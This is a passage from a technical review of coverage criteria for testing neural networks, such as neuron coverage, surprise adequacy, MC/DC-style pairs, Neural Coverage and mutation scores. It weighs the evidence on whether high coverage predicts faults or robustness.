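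Usman and colleagues measured these criteria on standard test sets. TinyTaxiNet, the only regression network here, estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line from a tiny image. Scores are percentages:

| Criterion | LeNet-5 (digits) | ResNet20 (photographs) | TinyTaxiNet (runways) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | 96.1 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
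| k-multisection, k = 10 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Boundary | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Strong activation | 1.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. On the same images, ResNet20 has 100 per cent coverage at a threshold of zero and 14 per cent at 0.75, and there is no theory for choosing the threshold.

Low boundary scores are not a concern here, because the test images resemble the training images and so rarely push a neuron out of its training range. Full boundary coverage may also be impossible, because a ReLU never outputs less than zero. If a neuron output zero at some point in training, no test can lower its activation further. LeNet-5's boundary score is exactly half its strong-activation score, which is what the formulas give when L is empty.

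About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons never activated on any of its 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues note that a neuron that never activates may be superfluous, or the tests may have missed the inputs that activate it, but the coverage score is the same either way.

Their top-k figures are best ignored because they contradict the definition, under which a larger k can only raise the score. On LeNet-1, another digit classifier, the reported score falls from 89 per cent for k = 10 to 1 per cent for k = 1,000.

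### Measuring surprise

All these criteria treat neurons one at a time, or at most rank them. An input can keep every neuron within its usual range and still produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, is meant to detect such combinations. It uses the activation trace α(x) of an input x, which lists all the activations in a layer the tester chooses.

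Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one:

LSA(x) = −log f(α(x))

Here f is a probability density that the tester builds by placing a small bump at each training trace and averaging the bumps. Rarer traces get higher scores.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), the method that found so many errors in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, is a ratio of two distances:

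DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

xₐ is the training input whose trace is closest to that of x, among those in the class the network assigns to x. x_b is the training input from any other class whose trace is closest to that of xₐ. If the two distances are 3 and 4, the score is 0.75. A high score means that x lies far from its supposed class compared with the gap between the classes, so it may be near the boundary between them or in neither.

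A third version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a trace lies from the average of its class, accounting for how the activations usually vary together.

These scores apply to one input. To get a score for a suite, the tester picks an upper limit, divides the range from zero to that limit into m equal buckets, and computes surprise coverage:

SC(T) = (number of buckets containing at least one test) / m

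The suite should therefore contain inputs at every level of surprise. But two completely different images with the same surprise score count only once, because the score measures only how unusual an input is, not in what way.

Surprise can also be slow to compute. DSA compares every test with every training input. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, needed over 12 hours to score one test suite for ImageNet, which has about a million training images. The faster criteria took minutes. They could not run the Mahalanobis version on ImageNet, because for each of 1,000 classes it stores an entry for every pair of neurons.

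### Adapting MC/DC to networks

Each neuron's value depends on the neurons in the layer before it, somewhat as a decision in a program depends on its conditions. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) bases four coverage criteria on this similarity. The criteria count pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, with the earlier neuron as the condition and the later one as the decision.

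A neuron has a positive sign if its weighted sum is zero or more, so that the ReLU passes the sum on unchanged, and a negative sign otherwise. In sign-sign coverage, two tests cover a pair of neurons if the earlier neuron changes sign from one test to the other, no other neuron in its layer does, and the later neuron changes sign too.

Their example network has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, with all biases zero. The inputs count as layer one. The weighted sums in the second layer are

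p₁ = 4x₁ + x₂  p₂ = −2x₂  p₃ = −x₁ + x₂

The ReLU turns these into activations a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the weighted sums in the third layer are

q₁ = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃  q₂ = 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃  q₃ = −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃

For the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the second layer's activations are (0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and the weighted sums are:

| Input | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
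| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| Sign changes? | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

Only p₁ changes sign in the second layer, and q₁ changes sign in the third, so the two inputs cover the pair (p₁, q₁). They also cover (p₁, q₃).

Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the first neuron's sign independently affects the second's, but their example doesn't show that. If p₁ fell to −1 and the rest of its layer stayed the same, q₁ would drop from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. q₁ reaches −14 because of p₂, whose activation rises from 0 to 2 and is weighted by −7. The definition allows this change because p₂ keeps its sign. A condition held fixed in ordinary code can't vary at all, whereas a neuron that keeps its sign can still change by any amount. Sign-sign coverage therefore lacks the property that makes MC/DC convincing.

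The other three criteria cover changes that leave a sign alone:

| Criterion | Second-layer neurons | Third-layer neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | One changes sign, alone in its layer | Changes sign | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) |
| Value-sign (VS) | Values change but no signs do | Changes sign | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1): q₃ goes from 8 to −0.5 |
| Sign-value (SV) | One changes sign, alone in its layer | Keeps its sign but changes greatly | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1): q₂ goes from 12 to 2.1 |
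| Value-value (VV) | Values change but no signs do | Keeps its sign but changes greatly | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5): q₃ goes from 8 to 2.7 |

The tester has to decide what counts as a large change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They say they chose these thresholds empirically.

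Each criterion's score is the fraction of the network's pairs that the tests cover. The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the network. One of their digit classifiers has only 260 hidden neurons, in layers of 78, 62, 73 and 47, but 12,793 pairs between those layers. To find a test for a pair, their tool fixes the required signs, which makes the network linear, and solves a linear program for the nearest suitable input. Each program took between half a second and a second on a laptop, so trying every pair once would take nearly three hours. Keeping only the pairs with the ten largest weights into each later neuron reduces the total to 1,820, and in their experiments the scores hardly changed. For networks with millions of neurons, they use a gradient search instead, which may miss a suitable input.

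Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active in one of them. But a test set can have high neuron coverage and low sign-sign coverage. The standard test set gives LeNet-5 neuron coverage of 96 per cent and sign-sign coverage of 11 per cent. Sun and colleagues also found that sign-sign coverage rose steadily as they added more digits to a test set, which suggests that it responds to variety. But when Usman and colleagues grouped neurons into feature maps, which are sets of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image, sign-sign coverage was zero whether the test set contained one digit or all ten. Sign-sign coverage may depend more on how the tester groups the neurons than on the tests.

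Pairs of neurons are still a small part of a decision that runs through many layers. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces a path through the whole network. The method works backwards from the winning class's score, dividing it among the neurons in each layer by contribution. The largest contributors in each layer form the input's critical path. The method then clusters the training inputs' paths, merges each cluster into one typical path, and credits tests for paths at different distances from the typical ones. When Xie and colleagues masked the neurons on an input's path, the prediction changed 98.9 per cent of the time on average. This shows that the paths clearly matter to the predictions, which no one has shown for individual neurons above a threshold.

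### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues presented Neural Coverage (NLC) at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in 2023. It measures how widely the tests spread each layer's activations, instead of counting activated neurons. The neurons in a layer of a trained network vary together and have continuous outputs, so counting those above a threshold discards most of the information.

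For two neurons i and j in the same layer, the covariance over the test suite is

cᵢⱼ = E[(aᵢ − E[aᵢ]) (aⱼ − E[aⱼ])]

where E is the average over the tests. It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. For a layer with m neurons, these numbers form an m × m covariance matrix. NLC averages their absolute values in each layer and adds up the layers:

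NLC(T) = Σ over layers of (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

A layer of two neurons with variances of 4 and a covariance of −1 therefore contributes (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5.

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet eight requirements. A criterion should use continuous outputs and capture how neurons correlate, how a layer's outputs are distributed and where those outputs are dense. It should also be able to draw on the training data, run as matrix operations, need little computation to update after each new test and have no settings to tune. They judged that none of the twelve earlier criteria they compared meets all eight.

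Their experiments support the complaint about the earlier criteria. They made 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and compared these with the full test set of 10,000 images, which they regard as clearly more varied. On a ResNet50 classifier, the full test set raised k-multisection coverage (k = 100) by 8.5 points over what the training data had already covered, while the noisy copies raised it by 28.4 points. Most of the other criteria also favoured the copies, apparently because there were more of them. NLC rose by 1.03 for the full test set and 0.47 for the copies, and it ranked the image sets as expected on all three image classifiers.

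### The case against NLC

Three years later, at the same conference, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Two of them have a stake in the dispute because they had helped to invent surprise adequacy, one of the measures NLC was supposed to improve on, but the group's main objection rests on simple arithmetic.

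Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is zero, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5. The suite's score falls by more than a third, even though no tests were removed.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so their implementation updates the score only when the variance rises. This prevents the drop but makes the score depend on the order of the tests. The score stays at 100 if the ±10 tests come first, because the ±5 tests are then ignored, but rises from 25 to only 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest scores. The gap ranged from 0.84 per cent for one CIFAR-10 classifier to 10.42 per cent for one ImageNet classifier.

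Kim and colleagues also object to the way NLC summarises the covariance matrix. Consider two layers of three neurons, all with a variance of 4. In one layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3, while neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated. In the other, only neurons 1 and 3 are correlated, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the matrix entries add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC gives both layers the same score. They would prefer the determinant of the matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over and is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. A practical drawback is that the determinant is zero if even one neuron in the layer never varies, or if the suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons.

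NLC adds up the results for all the layers, but the last layer contributed over 89 per cent of the total in every case examined, so NLC hardly reflects the rest of the network. Reporting each layer separately would fix this but leave no single number to compare.

Kim and colleagues' challenge to the experiments is less convincing. They argue that noisy copies of 100 images may be just as varied as 10,000 real ones, and show that the average pattern of activations is nearly the same in both sets. But a random sample of 100 images usually has about the same average as the whole set, so similar averages don't show that the two sets are equally varied.

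### Does a criterion have to behave like code coverage?

Kim and colleagues start from a textbook definition, in which a coverage criterion is a rule that sets requirements for a test suite to meet. On that definition, a coverage score should have three properties. It should be monotone, meaning that adding tests never lowers it, because a requirement that one test has met stays met when more tests are added. It should not depend on the order of the tests, because order doesn't change which requirements the suite meets. And it should have an upper bound, because the list of requirements is finite, so developers know when to stop.

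NLC has no upper bound, and Yuan and colleagues see no need for one. They advise developers to push the score as high as they can. A list of requirements would mean choosing where to divide continuous outputs, and they found that such choices strongly affect the results. One criterion, which counts clusters of activation traces, needed a distance threshold 100 times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the smaller threshold put nearly every ImageNet image in its own cluster.

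Order-independence is the hardest of the three to give up. If the score is to be safety evidence, two engineers who run the same tests on the same network in a different order should get the same score. NLC's plain formula has this property, but the repaired version does not.

A coverage measure should also be monotone, meaning that adding tests never lowers the score. Under the plain formula, a team could raise its score by deleting the ±5 tests. A measure can be monotone and still keep continuous outputs. One example is the gap between a neuron's lowest and highest activation over the suite. This gap needs no threshold, never shrinks when tests are added and does not depend on their order, though it ignores how the activations are distributed in between.

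The case for an upper bound is weaker. A ReLU network may be unable to reach the maximum boundary coverage, and surprise coverage has a maximum only because the tester picked an upper limit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is rarely practical, even for ordinary software.

NLC can still be useful for guiding a fuzzer, which handles inputs in sequence anyway and only needs to check whether the latest one produced something new. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could work for this purpose.

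### Mutation scores

Mutation testing avoids the question of which activations to count. Testers deliberately damage the network to produce many faulty versions, called mutants, and check whether the test suite can distinguish them from the original. A suite that cannot detect faults someone planted is unlikely to be good at finding unknown ones. The score is

MS(T) = (number of mutants killed) / (number of mutants)

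where a suite kills a mutant if it exposes a difference from the original.

Model-level tools such as DeepMutation++ alter the trained network directly, for example by adding noise to its weights. This is quick, but developers do not usually introduce faults by changing weights directly. Source-level tools such as DeepCrime insert a fault before training, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate, and then retrain the network. These faults are more realistic but take much more computation to produce.

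Deciding whether a mutant differs from the original is harder for neural networks than for ordinary programs, because training involves randomness and two networks trained from identical code will disagree on some inputs. DeepCrime therefore trains several copies of the original and of each mutant, and counts a mutant as killed only if the accuracies differ by more than chance would explain. Adding many easy tests can then hide a difference that a few hard ones had revealed, so even a mutation score can fall. This could not happen if one differing output were enough to kill a mutant.

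Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to make 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the standard test set killed 44. The 57 survivors are ambiguous, like TinyTaxiNet's inactive neurons. The tests may be weak, or some of the planted faults may have done no real harm.

### Choosing a criterion

Until recently, comparing these measures meant getting research prototypes to run, some of which were broken or had never been published. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) describe ADEPT, a toolkit that runs several of the measures with one command. It includes the neuron-counting criteria, two kinds of surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, both kinds of mutation score and a measure of how well the tests cover the boundaries between classes. It also saves intermediate results, such as activation ranges and trained mutants, so that scoring a second test suite takes less computation. It works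 only with networks built in the Keras library.

The criteria differ a good deal in what they require:

| Criterion | What it counts | What it needs | Cost and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons activated above a threshold | A threshold | One run per test; often nearly full after a few tests |
| k-multisection | Sections of each neuron's training range | Training data and k | One run per test; full coverage takes at least k tests |
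| Boundary and strong activation | Neurons pushed beyond their training range | Training data | One run per test; ordinary tests score a few per cent |
| Top-k | Neurons among the most active in their layer | k | One run per test |
| Surprise coverage | Levels of surprise | Training data, a layer, an upper limit and buckets | The distance version compares each test with all the training data |
| MC/DC-style criteria | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers | A definition of a great change, except for sign-sign | Compares pairs of tests; the number of neuron pairs grows quickly |
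| Neuron path coverage | Distances from typical decision paths | Training data, weights and clustering | A backward pass for each test |
| NLC | Spread and correlation within each layer | No settings; training data optional | A matrix for each layer; no maximum |
| Mutation score | Planted faults detected | A set of mutants | Every test runs on every mutant; source-level mutants also need training |

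The strictest criterion, safety coverage, requires a test for every activation pattern. It resembles path coverage in ordinary software, which requires a test for every route through the program. As in verification, the number of possible patterns doubles with every neuron, and Sun and colleagues consider the criterion intractable.

Xie and colleagues note that a handful of inputs satisfies a criterion that is too coarse, leaving whole kinds of behaviour untested, while a criterion that is too fine requires a huge number of inputs, many of which make the network do almost the same thing. Adjusting settings such as k makes a criterion coarser or finer, but does not show how fine it should be.

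MC/DC avoids the dilemma in ordinary software because programmers wrote the conditions, and each one means something. Nobody has found a unit in a neural network that is as meaningful and as easy to count. A coverage percentage is therefore uninformative unless the tester also reports the criterion and its settings. On LeNet-5, the same 10,000 test images achieve 96 per cent neuron coverage and 1 per cent strong-activation coverage.

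## Does high coverage mean a well-tested network?

Developers usually offer a high coverage score as evidence that few undiscovered faults remain. They reason that the tests have exercised most of what the network can do, and that any faults there would have made tests fail.

If high coverage means a network is well tested, test suites with higher coverage should find more faults than others for the same network, and retraining the network on inputs that raise coverage should make it more reliable. Some researchers also expected networks with high coverage to be more robust to adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing published between 2019 and May 2025. The results are mostly discouraging, although some of the experiments were poorly suited to testing these predictions.

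### Coverage or adversarial search?

The researchers who proposed the early criteria supported them mainly with adversarial examples. Their tools searched for inputs that raised coverage, the network got many of those inputs wrong, and the researchers concluded that raising coverage had exposed the errors. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) suggested that the tools found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because they raised coverage. DeepXplore, for example, pushes one network towards a wrong answer and adds a separate term for activating inactive neurons. A search of this kind would find errors even without the coverage term.

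Li and colleagues also questioned the assumption that one test per group of inputs is enough. Coverage testing takes this assumption from ordinary software testing, where testers divide the possible inputs into groups and assume that the inputs in a group either all pass or all fail. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) repeats the objection that adversarial examples occur throughout the groups that the coverage criteria define. A photograph and its adversarial copy can put a neuron in the same section of its range, and the network may get only one of them right, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the network handles the rest of the group correctly.

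In preliminary experiments with natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified. Cody and colleagues reply that their own results falsify this, because their digit classifier did much worse on images with new combinations of features, such as the digit and the darkness of the image. But they measured coverage of these combinations, not of neuron activations. They argue that measuring the data amounts to measuring the network's input layer, which is unconvincing because the network has no input neuron for a feature like "contains a closed loop". Their result is a good reason to measure coverage of the inputs, but it doesn't refute Li and colleagues' criticism of hidden-neuron coverage.

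### Are networks with high coverage more robust?

The largest early experiment compared networks instead of test suites. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 14 classifiers on MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from one attack to the training data. This gave them 100 networks, and they measured eight kinds of coverage on each. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

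One of their robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates how far an input can change before the network's answer might change. To compare it with coverage they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of networks in which the one with higher coverage is more robust, and D is the number in which it is less robust. Ties are left out. A value of −0.2 means that the network with higher coverage is more robust in 40 per cent of pairs.

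For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. The only positive correlation was between strong-activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, and it was weak. After retraining, Dong and colleagues compared the increase in coverage from the adversarial examples with the improvement in the network's robustness. They found no positive correlation for any criterion.

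The comparison between networks is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network trained on a given dataset, so any difference in coverage came from the networks. The result shows that coverage is not a reliable way to decide which of two networks is more robust, but it doesn't establish whether a suite with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network.

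### Raising coverage on purpose

In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces a better suite. They added a term to two well-known adversarial attacks that rewarded more varied activations, and compared the resulting test suites. In most of their configurations, the suites with higher coverage exposed fewer errors and contained less natural images. The network's answers on those suites were also concentrated in fewer classes. Guo and colleagues describe the measure used for this, which for K classes comes to

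−Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

where pₖ is the share of tests that the network assigns to class k. If the network's answers are spread evenly over ten digits, the value is 1. If half of them are 3s and half are 8s, it is 0.30, and the suite is probably exposing only a few kinds of mistake.

Yan, Tao and colleagues compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, with projected gradient descent in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). Projected gradient descent is an attack that repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. The attack was better at finding errors, and also training the networks on inputs that raised coverage did not reliably make them more robust. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with more datasets, networks and methods in *Revisiting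 Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and reached the same conclusions.

They also found that retraining on the attack's inputs did not repair the errors that the fuzzer had found. Yan and colleagues thought this was because the fuzzer could alter images in ways that a gradient method cannot, but when Yang and colleagues removed those alterations from the fuzzer, retraining still did not repair its errors. A fuzzer may therefore find fewer errors than an attack but different ones, which is a good reason to run both. This doesn't show that coverage makes the fuzzer useful, because that would require a comparison with the same fuzzer with coverage switched off.

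Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, ran a comparison of this kind on YOLOv3, a network that they trained to find people in photographs of crowds. They altered images and collected those on which its precision fell to at most 60 or 30 per cent of its precision on the original. In some runs, an altered image also had to achieve higher coverage than its original. They then retrained the network with the collected images. The table gives the average relative improvement in precision over the original network, in per cent:

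| Alterations in the retraining images | Test images | With coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, such as brightness and cropping | Clean | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.3 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9 | 36.4 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage condition added nothing. Leaving it out gave slightly better averages, but the differences are probably noise, because each average without the condition comes from only two networks. In the second row, those two improved by 58 and 69 per cent.

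The condition was also an unusual form of coverage guidance because it compared each altered image only with its own original. A fuzzer checks whether an image activates something that no earlier test has. An image could therefore meet the condition by activating neurons that hundreds of other tests had already activated. The experiment is good evidence against this filter but weaker evidence against coverage-guided fuzzing in general.

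### Why suite size matters

Large suites tend to have high coverage and to find many errors, so the two can rise together even if coverage is useless. Suppose each neuron in a network activates on 2 per cent of inputs and the network misclassifies 5 per cent of inputs, with no connection between the two. A random suite of n tests then covers, on average, a share of the neurons equal to

1 − 0.98ⁿ

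On average, a suite of 10 tests reaches 18 per cent coverage and finds half an error, while a suite of 100 tests reaches 87 per cent and finds five errors. Coverage and the number of errors found rise together, although coverage has no bearing on errors in this example.

The remedy is to compare suites of the same size, but many researchers have not done so. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, nine studies add error-causing inputs to a suite and examine how coverage changes, while five hold the suite's size fixed and vary how many such inputs it contains. Adding tests can't lower most coverage scores, so a study that only adds error-causing inputs is almost certain to find that coverage rises with errors.

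The result can reverse when the test sets are all the same size. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each set's sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on MC/DC, and the share of its images that were adversarial. It was −0.54, on a scale from −1 (the two measures put the sets in opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. This was a small experiment with one network and one attack, but the five other structural criteria in the study showed no moderate or strong positive correlation either.

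### Adversarial examples are not natural failures

These experiments use adversarial examples as a substitute for faults, which is convenient because researchers can make as many as they like. One of the attacks that Dong and colleagues used, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient ∇ₓJ shows how J changes with each pixel. The attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases J. No camera or weather produces this pattern of changes, and it can push activations to values that ordinary images rarely cause. A criterion that counts unusual activations may respond to the pattern but not to the network's mistakes on ordinary images.

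Pavlitskaya and colleagues' measurements suggest that neuron coverage can be a poor guide to a network's precision. On clean images, their original network had an average precision of 43 per cent and neuron coverage of 64.8 per cent. On adversarial images, precision fell to 29 per cent and coverage rose to 69.3 per cent. On corrupted images, precision fell to 25 per cent, but their table gives coverage of 63.7 per cent, slightly lower than on clean images. Their text seems to describe the corrupted images differently from the table, so this comparison is tentative. A tester who looked for a rise in coverage would have noticed the adversarial images but missed the corrupted ones, where precision was lowest.

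Another problem is that changing an image to generate a test input can also change the right answer. According to Guo and colleagues, Riccio and colleagues found in 2023 that test generators often produce valid inputs whose original label is no longer correct. Some of the "errors" that coverage appears to predict may therefore be correct answers.

### Natural images in suites of equal size

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) avoided both problems in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* by using natural images and comparing only suites of the same size. They used six combinations of dataset and network, with datasets that included digits, clothing, house numbers and photographs. For each combination, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. This gave 30 settings in which to compare a suite's score with the number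 of faults it found.

Like Zhang and colleagues, they counted groups of similar misclassified images instead of individual errors. To check the grouping, they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 85 per cent of the images in one group. It then correctly classified, on average, 67 per cent of the remaining images in that group but only 28 per cent of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to correspond, though not perfectly, to causes of misclassification.

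Besides seven coverage criteria, they tested measures of how varied the images are. The most successful was geometric diversity:

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

Each row of the matrix V lists the features of one image in the suite S, which the researchers took from a separate network trained on ImageNet. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.9, 0.1), almost the same as the first's, the diversity falls to 0.01.

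The table shows in how many of the 30 settings each measure had a positive and statistically significant correlation with the number of faults:

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
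| Strong-activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The coverage criteria showed a significant positive correlation in 18 of 210 cases. Chance alone would produce about five at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so there may be a faint connection. With only 60 suites per setting, a correlation below about 0.25 does not reach significance. For two of the networks, about four in five of the coverage correlations were positive, but most were below 0.2, which is too weak to help much in choosing between two suites.

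The researchers acknowledge that an inaccurate count of faults would weaken every correlation. But geometric diversity predicted the same imperfect counts in every setting, though only weakly. Its correlations were around 0.3, so it accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how the suites rank.

A single duplicate image reduces geometric diversity to zero, and so does having more images than features. It can also fall when a tester adds an image, so it does not meet one of the requirements that Kim and colleagues set for a coverage criterion. Testers should use it only to compare suites of equal size.

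The zero for distance-based surprise coverage is consistent with DSA's success at finding errors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. DSA found many errors of only a few kinds, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted kinds. Surprise coverage also rewards a suite for including unsurprising inputs.

More recent studies give mixed support for surprise coverage and little support for the other criteria. Guo and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2024) found surprise coverage to be a better indicator of natural errors than criteria based on individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some criteria correlated with how often a network breaks metamorphic relations, but the correlations were not consistent across test suite sizes, relations and datasets. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness.

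Most of this evidence comes from small or old image classifiers. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 50 used a version of the digit classifier LeNet. The results may not carry over to modern networks, but that is also true of the evidence in favour of the criteria.

### A fault has no location

Statement coverage is useful because a program's bugs usually sit in particular statements. Nothing comparable is true of the neurons in a network.

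A detector may miss pedestrians at night because its developers trained it mostly on daytime images. This fault isn't in any one neuron. Byun and colleagues point out that faults may come from the training data, the definition of the network or the software framework it runs on. Activating every neuron does not test for gaps in the training data, because daytime images alone may activate them all.

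A toy detector with two neurons shows how this can happen. The activation a₁ is 1 if there is a shape like a person and 0 otherwise, and a₂ is 1 if the scene is dark and 0 otherwise. The detector reports a pedestrian if

2a₁ − 3a₂ > 0

A pedestrian in daylight gives 2, and the detector correctly reports a pedestrian. An empty street at night gives −3, and the detector correctly reports an empty street. Both tests pass, and together they activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. But a pedestrian at night gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the detector misses the person. This error occurs only when both neurons are active at once, and neuron coverage does not measure combinations. Counting pairs of active neurons would reveal the missing test, but an error in a real network may depend on thousands of activations and on their exact values.

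A programmer can fix a bug without changing the rest of the program, but developers normally repair a network by retraining it, which can change weights throughout the network. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why higher coverage didn't lead to better retraining, since the retrained network may effectively be a new one. The coverage measured on the old network also doesn't apply to the retrained one, so developers have to measure it again.

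### The case for coverage

Defenders of coverage can fairly say that it was never meant to prove software correct. In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite detected. Even for these ordinary programs, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and faults detected among suites with the same number of tests. Programmers still find code coverage useful, mainly because low coverage shows them which code they have not tested.

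This argument applies exactly to neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, where a neuron that no test activates is like a statement that never runs. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every test, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so the tests don't check them. Suppose one of those weights should be 2 but is 1,000. Every test gives the same output either way. On a later input that raises the neuron's activation to 0.5, the mistake adds 499 to the sum in the next layer.

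The argument is weaker for other criteria. With a threshold of 0.75, an "uncovered" neuron may have output 0.7 on every test and affected every answer. An unreached section of a neuron's range is a kind of gap, but the network may behave the same way there as in the next section. An unreached region outside the training range may not correspond to any realistic input.

A second defence, which is partly true, is that coverage tracks how varied the tests are, and this is useful even if the connection with faults is hard to measure. *NCCR* (2025) reports that in three networks that classify digits, images of the same digit activate similar neurons, while images of different digits activate noticeably different ones. Adding a missing digit to the tests should therefore tend to raise coverage. Guo and colleagues describe two studies in which neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage increased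 with the number of classes in a test suite, mainly when the suite had few classes to begin with.

But a tester can count classes without looking inside the network, so coverage would be more useful if it detected subtler differences between images. The evidence that it does is weak. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with coverage in 175 settings and found a significant positive correlation in 13. Sun and colleagues' test with only 0s shows that coverage can be high even when the test images have no variety.

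Coverage can also be useful even if a high score doesn't mean that few faults remain. Byun and colleagues argue that testing gives more assurance when developers combine measures that depend on the network's structure with measures that don't. Usman and colleagues recommend using coverage reports to help understand and debug a network, though they accept that nobody yet knows which criterion shows that it has been tested enough.

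### What a coverage score supports

A coverage score measures how much of a network the tests exercised. For example, the 10,000 images in the standard test set for LeNet-5 activated 96 per cent of the network's neurons at least once. This does not show that the network is 96 per cent reliable or that only 4 per cent of its faults remain undiscovered. No study described here identifies a score above which a network has been tested enough, so a target such as 95 per cent is only a convention.

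A developer can use coverage scores to say that one test suite exercises more of a network than another if both scores come from the same network, criterion and settings. To claim that the higher-scoring suite is also better at finding faults, the developer would need evidence that the criterion predicts faults on natural inputs when suites are the same size, and so far that evidence is weak. Coverage scores from two different networks don't reliably show which one is safer. To estimate how often a network fails, a developer needs to measure failures on a random sample of the inputs it will receive in use.

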